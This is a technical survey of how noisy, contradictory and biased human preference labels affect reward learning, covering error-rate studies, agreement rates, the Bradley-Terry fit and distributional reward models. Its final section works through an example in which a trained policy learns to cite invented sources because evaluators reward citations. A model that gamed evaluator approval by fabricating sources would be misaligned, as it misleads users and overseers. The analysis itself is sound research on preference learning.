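Lee and colleagues tested two leading methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on walking with two legs, walking with four, and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO is the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm. PEBBLE reuses the agent's past experience and recalculates the rewards for that experience each time the reward model changes. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal evaluators but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues present the sizes of these effects only in graphs.

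A 10% error rate did more damage here than in most of the Atari games tested in 2018. One reason may be that Ibarz and colleagues also gave their agent recordings of an expert playing, which still guided it when the labels were wrong. Having few labels may also have hurt PEBBLE on the walking tasks, where it had at most 2,000. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it had 10,000 or 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks.

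On the four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal evaluators led to better policies than the Oracle. The Oracle names a winner however small the difference, which forces the reward model to learn to separate nearly identical clips, whereas a tie does not. Lee and colleagues also tested this robot with pairs the reward model was uncertain about. The Equal evaluator called more of these pairs equal than pairs chosen in other ways, but the resulting policies still did better.

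They also tried softening every label, counting the winner as 0.95 instead of 1, but this brought only marginal gains with the Mistake evaluator. Unlike the allowance for slips in Christiano and colleagues' formula, this softening shrinks the learned gaps further.

### Language models

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports a similar test on text. A small language model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight replies to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The prompts asked for summaries of Reddit posts or for an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The researchers labelled the pairs using scores from the reference reward, a reward model with 11 billion parameters. They then added errors to the labels and trained the small model on them with DPO. They measured its win rate,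 the share of prompts on which the reference reward scored the trained model's reply above the untrained model's.

They made errors in three ways:

- by reversing each label with a fixed probability;
- by simulating an evaluator who hesitates as in the Bradley-Terry model, with an adjustable amount of hesitation;
- by adding a random error to the score of each reply and then choosing the reply with the higher result.

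They tuned each source to produce error rates from 5% to 50%, and repeated every experiment five to ten times.

Below an error rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model won more than half of its comparisons at 45% error, but fewer than half at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Training the model on those labels made it worse than not training it.

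The number of noisy labels needed to match one correct label rises slowly at first and steeply as the error rate nears 50%, which helps to explain this shape. If a developer starts with far more labels than the task needs, the first errors barely affect the policy, and it gets much worse only when few useful labels are left. The Reddit training set has 93,000 entries. If Gao and colleagues used all of them, four pairs each would give about 370,000 labels, and at an error rate of 45% those would still be worth about 3,700 correct ones.

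Gao and colleagues also collected published error rates for real preference data. They cite 19 to 37% for crowdworkers judging chatbot answers, and 21 to 37% for reward models on several datasets. Much of this error may be ordinary hesitation. To produce an error rate of 20% on the summaries, they had to set the simulated evaluator's hesitation slightly below the amount that the reference reward implies under the Bradley-Terry model. At exactly that amount, the evaluator would choose the lower-scoring summary in 20 to 25% of pairs and the lower-scoring conversational reply in 25 to 30%. An evaluator can differ from the reference reward on a quarter of the pairs without being careless, because two responses from the same model often have similar scores.

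These results come from one small model and one training method. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the win rate measures how well the policy learned that model's standard, which may differ from what people prefer.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests in 2026, using the reward model that learns its own thresholds for seven levels of preference. They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels in two ways. When they replaced 25% of the labels with random levels, the reward model did as well on RewardBench as with clean labels, and it still learned something useful when they replaced 50%. In the other version, they moved labels by one level, for example from "better" to "slightly better". Even when they moved every label, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels.

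The second result is less remarkable than it sounds, because a shift of one level can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but not into "slightly worse". All the labels may therefore be corrupted without any of them reversing a preference. Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the result to the learned thresholds, which can adapt when evaluators use the scale too generously or too strictly. That is plausible, but an ordinary reward model that uses only the direction of each label would also have kept most of its information.

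### When most labels contradict the reward

A 2026 analysis of human labels for Adroit, a simulated robot hand, found that 55 to 60% of them contradicted the task's reward, which makes them errors by the definition of the error rate.

Carelessness can't explain evaluators contradicting the reward in 55 to 60% of pairs. An evaluator who clicks at random contradicts it in about half of them, and one who sometimes pays attention contradicts it less often. Chance could push the share above one half in a small sample, but with 1,000 random answers it would fall between 47 and 53% about 95% of the time. A steady rate above that range means that the labels contain information and that, on balance, they favor the clip with the lower reward.

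Evaluators may have been judging by a different standard from the reward. Suppose the hand has to drive in a nail with a hammer, and the reward depends mostly on how far the nail has moved. In one clip the hand picks up the hammer neatly but hasn't struck the nail yet, and in the other it bumps the nail by accident. A person would probably prefer the first clip, but the reward is higher for the second. The evaluators may also have misunderstood the task, or been unable to see what the reward measures. A program that recorded their answers in reverse would produce the same figure.

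Measuring how often evaluators agree would help tell these cases apart. If they agree much more often than they would by guessing, they share either a standard or a misunderstanding. To find out which, a developer could train one policy on the labels and another on the task's reward, then ask people who understand the task to compare the results. If those people prefer the policy trained on the labels, it makes little sense to call the labels errors.

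The distinction matters at lower rates too. In the study by Metcalf and colleagues, the crowd's first labels for running were about as useful for training as the program's, although 42% of them did not match the hand-written reward.

### The results side by side

| Experiment | Task | Source of error | Error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | nine Atari games | deliberate mislabelling | 5–10% | minor in most games, serious in Montezuma's Revenge |
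| Brown and colleagues, 2019 | Hopper | neighbours swapped in a ranking | up to about 15% of pairs | relatively little |
| Brown and colleagues, 2019 | eight Atari games | crowdworkers, most common of six answers | 12–41% of pairs | agent beat the best recording in 5 games, compared with 7 for a correct ranking |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | four robot tasks | random reversals | 10% | often poor results with both methods |
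| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | summaries and conversation | three kinds of simulated error | below 30% | under 10 points of win rate for each 10 points of error |
| | | | above 40% | 20–30 points for each 10 |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, 2026 | scoring replies | random replacement among seven levels | 25% replaced | none on RewardBench |
| | | | 50% replaced | accuracy falls, but some learning remains |
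| | | shift by one level | 100% shifted | accuracy of 80.8–84.6%, compared with 84.3% |

### Why there is no single threshold

The rates in the table count different things. If an evaluator chooses between two options and a program replaces a share $s$ of her answers at random, half of the replacements match the original, so only $s/2$ of the labels are reversed. A method that tolerates 50% random replacement has tolerated an error rate of 25%. With seven levels of preference, three point the opposite way and one is a tie, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. On the scale Gao and colleagues used, this is still in the range where errors do little harm.

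The crowd's error rates in the T-REX experiment were measured after voting, so they understate how often individual workers were wrong. If workers made independent mistakes and never answered "not sure", each would need to be right only about 55% of the time for the most common of six answers to be right 63% of the time, as in Beam Rider. Brown and colleagues suspect that some workers clicked at random.

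Rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, so both clips in a pair usually earn nothing, and the simulated evaluator calls them equal. Suppose only 5% of the 6,800 pairs differ in score. The evaluator then prefers one clip in 340 pairs and calls the other 6,460 ties. If it reverses 10% of these preferences, the reward model gets 306 correct preferences and 34 wrong ones. If it also turns 10% of the ties into preferences, it adds 646 false ones, about two for every correct preference. Ibarz and colleagues don't specify which pairs their deliberate errors affected. Either way, a game with few rewards gives the reward model little evidence for correcting mistakes. All of the tasks in *B-Pref* give rewards frequently, so its results don't cover this case.

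**The number of labels.** By the label-cost factor, 6,800 labels with 10% random errors carry about as much information as 4,350 correct ones. Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on 3,400 correct labels, which shows roughly the effect of losing that much information. Without an expert's recordings, reducing the labels from 6,800 to 3,400 left the Pong score at 19 and lowered the Enduro score only from 1,600 to 1,400. Scores in Beam Rider and Qbert even rose. The Breakout score fell from 100 to 40, though it varies a lot between runs. A 10% error rate could hardly have done much damage in most of these games. It could have done more in Montezuma's Revenge, one of the games where agents with an expert's recordings kept improving as they got more labels.

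**How close the pairs are.** The Hopper experiment swapped neighbours in the ranking, which were often similar in quality. The Mistake evaluator in *B-Pref* reverses obvious pairs as often as close ones, which may be one reason a lower error rate did more harm there. Results on Enduro also suggest that close pairs matter less. The game's score rises almost continuously, so the simulated evaluator often chose between clips that differed by a single point. The reward model of Ibarz and colleagues failed to learn many of those preferences but learned about important events such as crashes, and the agent played better than the human expert.

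The text experiments fit this explanation less well. Gao and colleagues used three sources of error, two of which mainly affect close pairs, but found no significant difference in harm between the three at the same error rate. Yu, by contrast, found that errors near ties did almost no harm at a rate where independent errors ruined training. The results may differ partly because of how success was measured, though neither study tested this. A win rate gives a narrow win as much credit as a wide one, so getting small differences wrong lowers a policy's score more.

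**The measure of success.** Brown and colleagues counted an agent as successful if it beat the best of 12 recordings of poor play. The Seaquest agent trained on the crowd's labels passed this test with 655 points. For comparison, Ibarz and colleagues list an agent that reached 12,400 with the true score and an expert's recordings. The two agents had very different help, but 655 would hardly count as a success by normalised return, the measure used in *B-Pref*. The Breakout result looks good by either standard, with 253 points against the comparison agent's 310.

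Gao and colleagues count any win rate above 50% as a benefit, so their result at a 45% error rate means the policy was better than the model it started from, though still far worse than a policy trained on correct labels. Afsharrad and colleagues measured only how often the reward model ranked two replies correctly, and didn't train a policy on the corrupted labels. This measure can miss damage, because label errors shrink the gaps between rewards before they change the order, as Wu found.

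A developer who wants to know the tolerance for a particular task can test it by adding errors to the labels already collected. If a share $\varepsilon$ of them is wrong and the developer reverses a further share $\delta$ at random, the new error rate is

$$\varepsilon + \delta - 2\varepsilon\delta,$$

because some reversals correct a label that was wrong. Reversing a tenth of the labels in a set with 20% errors therefore raises the rate to 26%. If the policy barely changes, the developer probably has little to gain from cleaning the labels. If it gets much worse, the errors already in the data are probably doing damage too.

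## Rankings that contradict one another

When researchers add errors to a simulated evaluator's answers, they know the correct ranking and can count the errors. With labels from people, there may be no correct ranking. An evaluator may choose A over B in the morning and B over A in the afternoon, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two evaluators may also disagree about A and B. No single ranking fits all the labels in any of these cases, but a single reward function can still represent some of them.

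### Changed answers, circles and disagreements

A reward function that only ranks behaviours can't represent any contradiction, because if A has the higher reward, every label that prefers B is wrong. The Bradley-Terry model can represent an evaluator changing their answer, since it gives both answers a probability.

The model also allows for some circles, in which an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and an evaluator judges each pair once, choosing with the probabilities the model predicts. Her answers form a circle about 13% of the time. This rises to 25% if the three rewards are equal, and falls to less than once in 10,000 tries if they are 10, 5 and 0.

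These chance circles have to go round in both directions equally often. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, give this condition as the product rule:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(A \succ C)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(B \succ A).$$

With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, each side of the equation is 0.064. In logarithms, the same rule is that the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

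An evaluator whose preferences consistently form a cycle breaks this rule. Say she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. A's reward would have to be 1 above B's, B's 1 above C's, and C's 1 above A's, which is impossible. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a part that rewards can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. This evaluator's preferences are entirely cyclic. The best fit gives all three behaviours the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, although she clearly prefers one behaviour in every pair.

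Circles like this can arise even when an evaluator is careful. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) points out that they can be systematic when the options differ in several respects and the deciding respect varies between comparisons. An evaluator of medical answers might choose the more accurate one, or the clearer one if the two are about equally accurate. Let A be the clearest and least accurate answer, C the most accurate and least clear, and B in between on both. A and B are close enough in accuracy that she picks A for clarity, and she picks B over C for the same reason. But A and C differ enough in accuracy that she picks C. Because she followed her rule each time, asking her to concentrate wouldn't remove the circle.

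When evaluators disagree, the Bradley-Terry model treats the group as one person whose choices vary. The model can fit the share of evaluators who prefer each option in a pair if those shares obey the product rule, but the resulting reward may not match any individual evaluator's preferences.

A developer has to check for changed answers and circles separately. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A judge who invents a new random ranking each session never produces a circle within a session, but contradicts the ranking from the previous session. A judge who always gives the same circular answers never changes an answer. In the paper's tests, language models compared homeless households and emergency patients by urgency. Llama's answers contained the fewest circles, while Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable.

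Evaluators may also change their answers because their standards shift over months of work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, calls this labeler drift. To detect it, the researchers had evaluators compare a summary from an early model with one written by a person in most batches, and tracked how often they chose each. The proportions stayed roughly constant, which is reassuring about the group's average, but individual evaluators could still have drifted in opposite directions.

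### Counting the circles

Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced the standard measure of how circular a set of answers is. It needs one answer, without ties, for every pair. They called three behaviours that beat each other in a circle a circular triad. For $n$ behaviours, of which behaviour $i$ wins $w_i$ comparisons, the number of circular triads is

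$$T = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

The first term is the number of ways to choose three behaviours. If the three don't form a circle, exactly one of them beats the other two. A behaviour with $w_i$ wins beats both others in $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ groups of three, so the sum is the number of groups without a circle.

The largest possible number of circles is $(n^3-n)/24$ for odd $n$ and $(n^3-4n)/24$ for even $n$. The coefficient of consistence compares the actual number with this maximum:

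$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}.$$

It is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when there are as many as possible.

Suppose an evaluator compares five behaviours. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The numbers of wins are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. There are 10 groups of three. In 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of them, one behaviour beats the other two, which leaves 2 circles (B, C, E and B, D, E). Five behaviours can produce at most 5 circles, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

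With so few behaviours, a coefficient of 0.6 is weak evidence of any consistency. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the ten pairs would get two or fewer circular triads, and so a coefficient of at least 0.6, 47% of the time. Random answers make a quarter of all triads circular on average, and the average coefficient that results depends on the number of behaviours.

| Behaviours compared | 5 | 9 | 15 | 101 |
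|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average coefficient for random answers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only reasons of simplicity and convenience for counting circular triads. He proposed using the smallest number of answers that would have to be reversed to get a consistent ranking. In the example that number is 1, because if B had beaten E, every answer would fit the order A, B, C, D, E. One mistaken answer can produce several circular triads, and it produces more when the two items are further apart in the ranking.

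*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) extends the count of inconsistent triads to rankings with ties. It finds that four options can form four inconsistent triads when ties are allowed, but at most two when they are not. In one of the new types, A is equal to B and B is equal to C, but A is better than C. An evaluator with a just-noticeable difference will answer this way whenever the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C are each below her threshold but their sum is above it. This triad counts as inconsistent, although a single reward with a tie threshold explains it.

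Most preference datasets don't allow this check. An evaluator who ranks nine replies from best to worst, as in the InstructGPT work, can't produce a circle, because the program derives all 36 pairs from her ranking. Her coefficient is therefore 1 regardless of her actual preferences. When evaluators judge pairs separately, a triad can be checked only if somebody has judged all three of its pairs. Pokharel and colleagues show that the share of circles among such complete triads still gives an unbiased estimate. But if evaluators judge 1% of the possible pairs, chosen at random, only one triad in a million is complete.

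### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with contradictions

At the best fit, the labels' pulls on each behaviour's reward cancel out. This happens when the model predicts as many wins for every behaviour as it actually had:

$$\sum_{j} n_{ij}\,\sigma(R_i - R_j) = w_i,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. The results therefore enter the fit only as total wins. If evaluators compare every pair equally often, the left side is larger for a behaviour with a higher reward, so the fit ranks behaviours by their total wins. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that this depends on the curve $\sigma$ rising everywhere. In the variant it proposes, the curve can have flat stretches, and the two rankings can then differ.

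For a given set of comparisons, the fitted rewards depend on how many each behaviour wins, not on which behaviours it beats. Hamilton and colleagues take one win each for A over B, B over C and C over A, and reverse all three. Each behaviour loses one win and gains another, so the totals and the fitted rewards stay the same. If the evaluator's preferences really are circular, the learned rewards do not reflect this.

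In the example with five behaviours, B and C both have two wins and get the same reward, even though B beat C. D and E have one win each and also get equal rewards, 1.10 below B and C. A has no finite reward because it never lost. If B had beaten E, the answers would contain no contradiction, and none of the gaps between rewards would be finite.

Ranking by total wins can also contradict the majority preference between two options. Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 95%. Over 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 115, B wins 140 and C wins 45. The fit gives B the highest reward, 1.43, followed by A at 1.06 and C at 0, even though A beats both B and C in most comparisons.

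| Comparison | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 41% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 74% |
| B preferred to C | 95% | 81% |

The majorities rank A above B above C without a cycle, but the shares break the product rule. If A beats B narrowly and B beats C by a wide margin, A should also beat C by a wide margin, but it wins only 60% of the time. The fit can't match all three shares, so it misses each by 14 percentage points, which is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

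The order also depends on how often evaluators see each pair. If they compare A with B more than 3.5 times as often as they compare either with C, the fit puts A first, even though nobody's opinion has changed. A developer who chooses pairs for their usefulness to training, such as those on which several reward models disagree, therefore also determines how the fit settles contradictions, probably without meaning to.

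These results hold exactly when every behaviour has its own freely adjustable reward. A neural network pools similar behaviours, so for text, what matters is usually the combined wins of a group of similar replies.

### How often evaluators agree

Evaluators often disagreed in early work on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues report that when Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts in 2019, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The researchers agreed with the hired evaluators only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Choosing at random would have given 25%.

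The 2020 summarisation project trained its evaluators closely, with feedback, a shared chat room and occasional video calls. Evaluators compared summaries in pairs, so random choices would agree 50% of the time. Evaluators agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one set of summaries that researchers had also judged, evaluators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the hardest comparisons and least proficient evaluators to about 85% for the easiest comparisons and most proficient evaluators.

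In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data. A second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, reported about 63% agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers. The company had mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

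Agreement has not risen steadily since then. *HREF* (2024) measured an average of 67.0% across 11 kinds of instruction, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3%. *RMB* (2024) reports 70% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), agreement approached 80%. The experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time. Agreement was also 71% among the experts who compared research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), and all three chose the same report for 57.8% of pairs.

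Social and emotional judgements produce the lowest recent agreement rates. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared replies in emotional conversations. The three possible pairs of evaluators agreed on 49.1%, 61.2% and 62.6% of comparisons, an average of 57.6%. In *SocialArena* (2026), three evaluators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, two agreed on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. Two evaluators picked at random would therefore have agreed 57% of the time. This is about the same as in *AttuneBench*, but *SocialArena*'s result is much better because chance agreement with four labels is 25%.

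Harder tasks may have offset the benefits of better evaluator training. Evaluators in early projects compared short summaries, while the experts of 2025 and 2026 judged long reports and finished professional work.

### From agreement to an error rate

Agreement is easy to measure, whereas an error rate requires knowing the right answer. The calculation that put the *GDPval* experts' error rate at nearly one in five works for any agreement rate $a$. It assumes that every pair has a right answer, that all evaluators miss it with the same probability $\varepsilon$ on every pair, in either direction, and that their errors are independent:

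$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 = \frac{1 + (1-2\varepsilon)^2}{2}.$$

Solving for the error rate gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For 73% agreement, $2a-1$ is 0.46, its square root is 0.68, and the error rate is 16%.

| Agreement | 58% | 63% | 67% | 71% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied error rate | 30% | 25% | 21% | 18% | 16% | 13% | 11% | 8% |

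Making up for random errors takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as would be needed without them. In terms of the agreement rate $a$, this factor is $1/(2a-1)$, which is 2.2 at 73% agreement and 6.3 at 58%.

If two evaluators have different error rates, $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon_1)(1-2\varepsilon_2)$. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, who agreed 63% of the time, may not be equally reliable. The crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time if the researchers were always right, while each group was wrong 25% of the time if both were equally good. In the summarisation project, evaluators agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other. Taken literally, the formula gives the researchers an error rate of 16% and the evaluators they had trained one of 10%. The margins of error, 4 and 2 percentage points, are wide enough that the two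 groups may have been equally good.

A model can agree with human evaluators more often than they agree with each other. If 83% of experts prefer A to B, two experts chosen at random agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always picks A agrees with 83% of them. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* therefore sets the bound too low when it treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with each other as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels. In *TaP*, language models agreed with human evaluators in up to 90.33% of cases, while the humans agreed with each other in just under 80%.

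Assuming that all pairs are equally hard makes the implied error rate too low. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and evaluators guess on the other half. Two evaluators would agree on 75% of pairs and each would be wrong on 25%, but the formula gives an error rate of 15%. Three evaluators per pair, a common number, are too few to reveal this, because with two possible answers the average agreement determines the share of unanimous pairs, however the difficulty varies. A fourth evaluator would help, since four would be unanimous on 56% of pairs in this example, compared with 53% if all pairs were equally hard. Errors that evaluators share also make the implied rate too low.

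Converting agreement rates into error rates fails altogether when people want different things. Suppose 84% of evaluators want a robot to be fast, 16% want it to move gracefully, and the two wishes conflict in every pair they compare. Two randomly chosen evaluators then agree 73% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 16%, even though nobody has made an error and the 16% is the share of evaluators who prefer graceful movement.

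Showing evaluators the same pairs twice would help to separate slips from differences in what evaluators want. If they all want the same thing but each slips 16% of the time, they agree with their own earlier answers on 73% of pairs, the same rate at which they agree with each other. An evaluator who disagrees with the others because she wants something different would repeat her answers. If both happen together, with 12% of evaluators wanting the opposite of the rest and everybody slipping 5% of the time, evaluators agree with each other on 73% of pairs and with themselves on 90%. The repeats have to come late enough that people don't remember what they chose.

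After discussion, researchers in the summarisation project agreed on about 95% of the cases they had talked over, which suggests that most of their disagreements came from overlooked details or unclear criteria. However, some researchers may have given way to others, and colleagues on one project are more likely to want the same thing than the users of a product. The project also published a disagreement that more care might not resolve. Someone planning a wedding had written about her nerves before shopping for a dress. One summary covered her worries but attributed to her a doubt she had not quite expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of her point. Four evaluators chose the first and three chose the second.

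In that case people put different weights on accuracy and coverage. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked separate questions about such competing aims. Crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of pairs when asked which reply was more helpful, 66.53% when asked which was safer, and 61.65% when a single question combined the two. At least part of the disagreement over the combined question seems to come from how people weighed the two aims.

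### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats all these contradictions as effects of hidden context, meaning anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context may be the evaluator's identity, the question she was answering, the day of the week, or a momentary misjudgement. Let $u(a,z)$ be the utility of behaviour $a$ in context $z$. The reward model does not receive $z$, so it must assign each behaviour a single number that combines all contexts.

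They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. In reward learning, the Borda count of a behaviour is the average probability that people prefer it to another behaviour. The fitted reward is higher for A than for B exactly when A's Borda count is higher, which is again the ranking by total wins. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each behaviour any value.

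The shares of 55%, 60% and 95% could come from 100 evaluators, none of whom contradicts herself:

| Evaluators | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | B | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |
| 5 | B | A | C |
| 5 | A | C | B |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B gets 140 points, A 115 and C 45. But A beats every rival head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such a winner among the known defects of the Borda count. B's win can still be reasonable, because A is the last choice of 40 people and B of only 5, and a company might well prefer the reply that few people dislike.

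The influence of C is harder to defend. Without C in the data, A would beat B by 55 to 45. Hardly anyone wants C, yet including it changes which of the other two the policy learns to produce. Unlike the candidates in an election, which officials fix beforehand, the options in reward learning are whatever the current policy happens to generate, and they change during training.

The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from their preferences. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 units. But users prefer the response without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the reward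 model gives that response the higher reward.

More comparisons wouldn't help, because the labels would be the same whether the low-income students gained 1 unit or 1,000. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. A behaviour's Borda count is the share of all behaviours that a person values less, averaged over people. For a person's favourite behaviour, that share is the same whether she likes it slightly more than the next one or needs it badly.

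This isn't always a fault, because if the reward followed average utility, a few people with extreme wishes could decide the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider that potentially quite dangerous. They also show that the two orders agree when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every behaviour, provided the noise meets mild technical conditions. Ordinary hesitation may come close to this, but income doesn't, because it affects the value of the grant information far more than that of most other replies.

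Under the Borda count, as under other voting rules, evaluators can benefit from misreporting their preferences. Suppose 26 of the 50 evaluators whose true ranking is A, B, C instead report A, C, B. B's score drops from 140 to 114, and A wins with 115. To plan this, they would need to know roughly how the others will answer and how the developer will use the labels. Hired evaluators have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

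### Keeping the disagreement

Instead of averaging disagreement away, a reward model can learn how much of it there is. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single reward with a distribution, for example a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ for each behaviour. The probability of a label is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

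where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads the probability over a fixed set of possible utilities. If labels for a reply contradict each other more than its average standing would explain, training widens its distribution.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, where half of the labels record which reply is more helpful and the other half record which is less harmful. When the halves are mixed, the reward model is not given the criterion behind each label. The researchers measured the effect with $r^2$, the share of the variation in utility that the replies themselves explain. For the normal version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The other version's figures were lower but ranked in the same order.

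They then took pairs of replies to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers) and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
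| Normal distribution, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of utilities, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score a reply by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean. A reply that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other has a wide distribution, so its score falls. The improvement comes from this caution, because when the two models scored replies by the mean, they gave the harmful reply the higher score in 30.5% and 32.1% of cases, more often than the ordinary model did.

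The experiment tested reward models but didn't train a policy on them. The developer knows which question each label in this dataset answers, and so could train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them. The method is more useful when nobody has recorded the context, for instance when evaluators read the same instructions differently. A wide distribution doesn't show why the labels conflict, because careless answers and a real conflict of values can produce the same width. Someone still has to read the replies that the model flags.

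Developers can also keep a separate reward model for each person. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, did this for up to 100 simulated users with different preferences about how a robot should run or hop, such as its speed and energy use. They point out that an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy, since some users' rewards are much harder to learn from than others. Their method trains on an easily satisfied user first and uses the resulting policy as a starting point for the next. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method. With real people, each user would have to provide enough labels, and label consistently enough, to show what that person prefers.

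Separate rewards suit cases where people can have different things, such as the tone of a chatbot or the gait of their own robot. But a delivery robot on a public pavement can move at only one speed at a time, and a chatbot's rule about dangerous requests affects people who never use it, so someone has to choose for everyone. Averaging the labels amounts to choosing by Borda count, with weights that depend on who the evaluators were and which pairs they saw. The developer can make the choice deliberately with a record of who gave each label and which question it answered. This record takes almost no effort to keep but is hard to reconstruct later.

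## Errors that all point the same way

Disagreement among evaluators shows up in their labels, but a bias they all share is harder to notice because their labels agree with one another and a single reward function can fit them all.

Let $r$ be the reference reward and $b$ a bonus that evaluators give, without meaning to, for something that makes a behaviour look good. They then choose by the sum of the two:

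$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big((r_A + b_A) - (r_B + b_B)\big).$$

With unlimited labels, the Bradley-Terry fit recovers the differences in $r + b$ between behaviours exactly. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of $r + b$ more precise but brings it no closer to $r$. The bonus $b$ does harm only when some behaviours get more of it than others, because an equal bonus cancels when behaviours are compared.

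### When 95% of the labels are right

Suppose a language model gives three kinds of answers to factual questions. A correct answer has a true reward of 6, a wrong answer without a citation has 0, and a wrong answer that cites a nonexistent source has −3 because the citation misleads people further. Evaluators don't look up the sources, and citations impress them, so they add 12 to the reward of an answer that cites one. They therefore judge the wrong answers with fake citations to be worth 9.

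At first, only 1.3% of the answers cite an invented source. Half of the rest are correct and half are plainly wrong. In 95% of the pairs whose answers are of different kinds, neither answer cites an invented source, and evaluators almost always choose correctly. In the other 5%, one answer cites an invented source, and evaluators almost always choose that answer. About 95% of the labels for these pairs are therefore right.

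The reward model learns rewards of 6, 0 and 9. The table shows the best policy under these rewards for different values of $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| | Correct answers | Invented sources | Average reward as evaluators judge it | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 1.3% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 86% | 10% | 6.0 | 4.8 |
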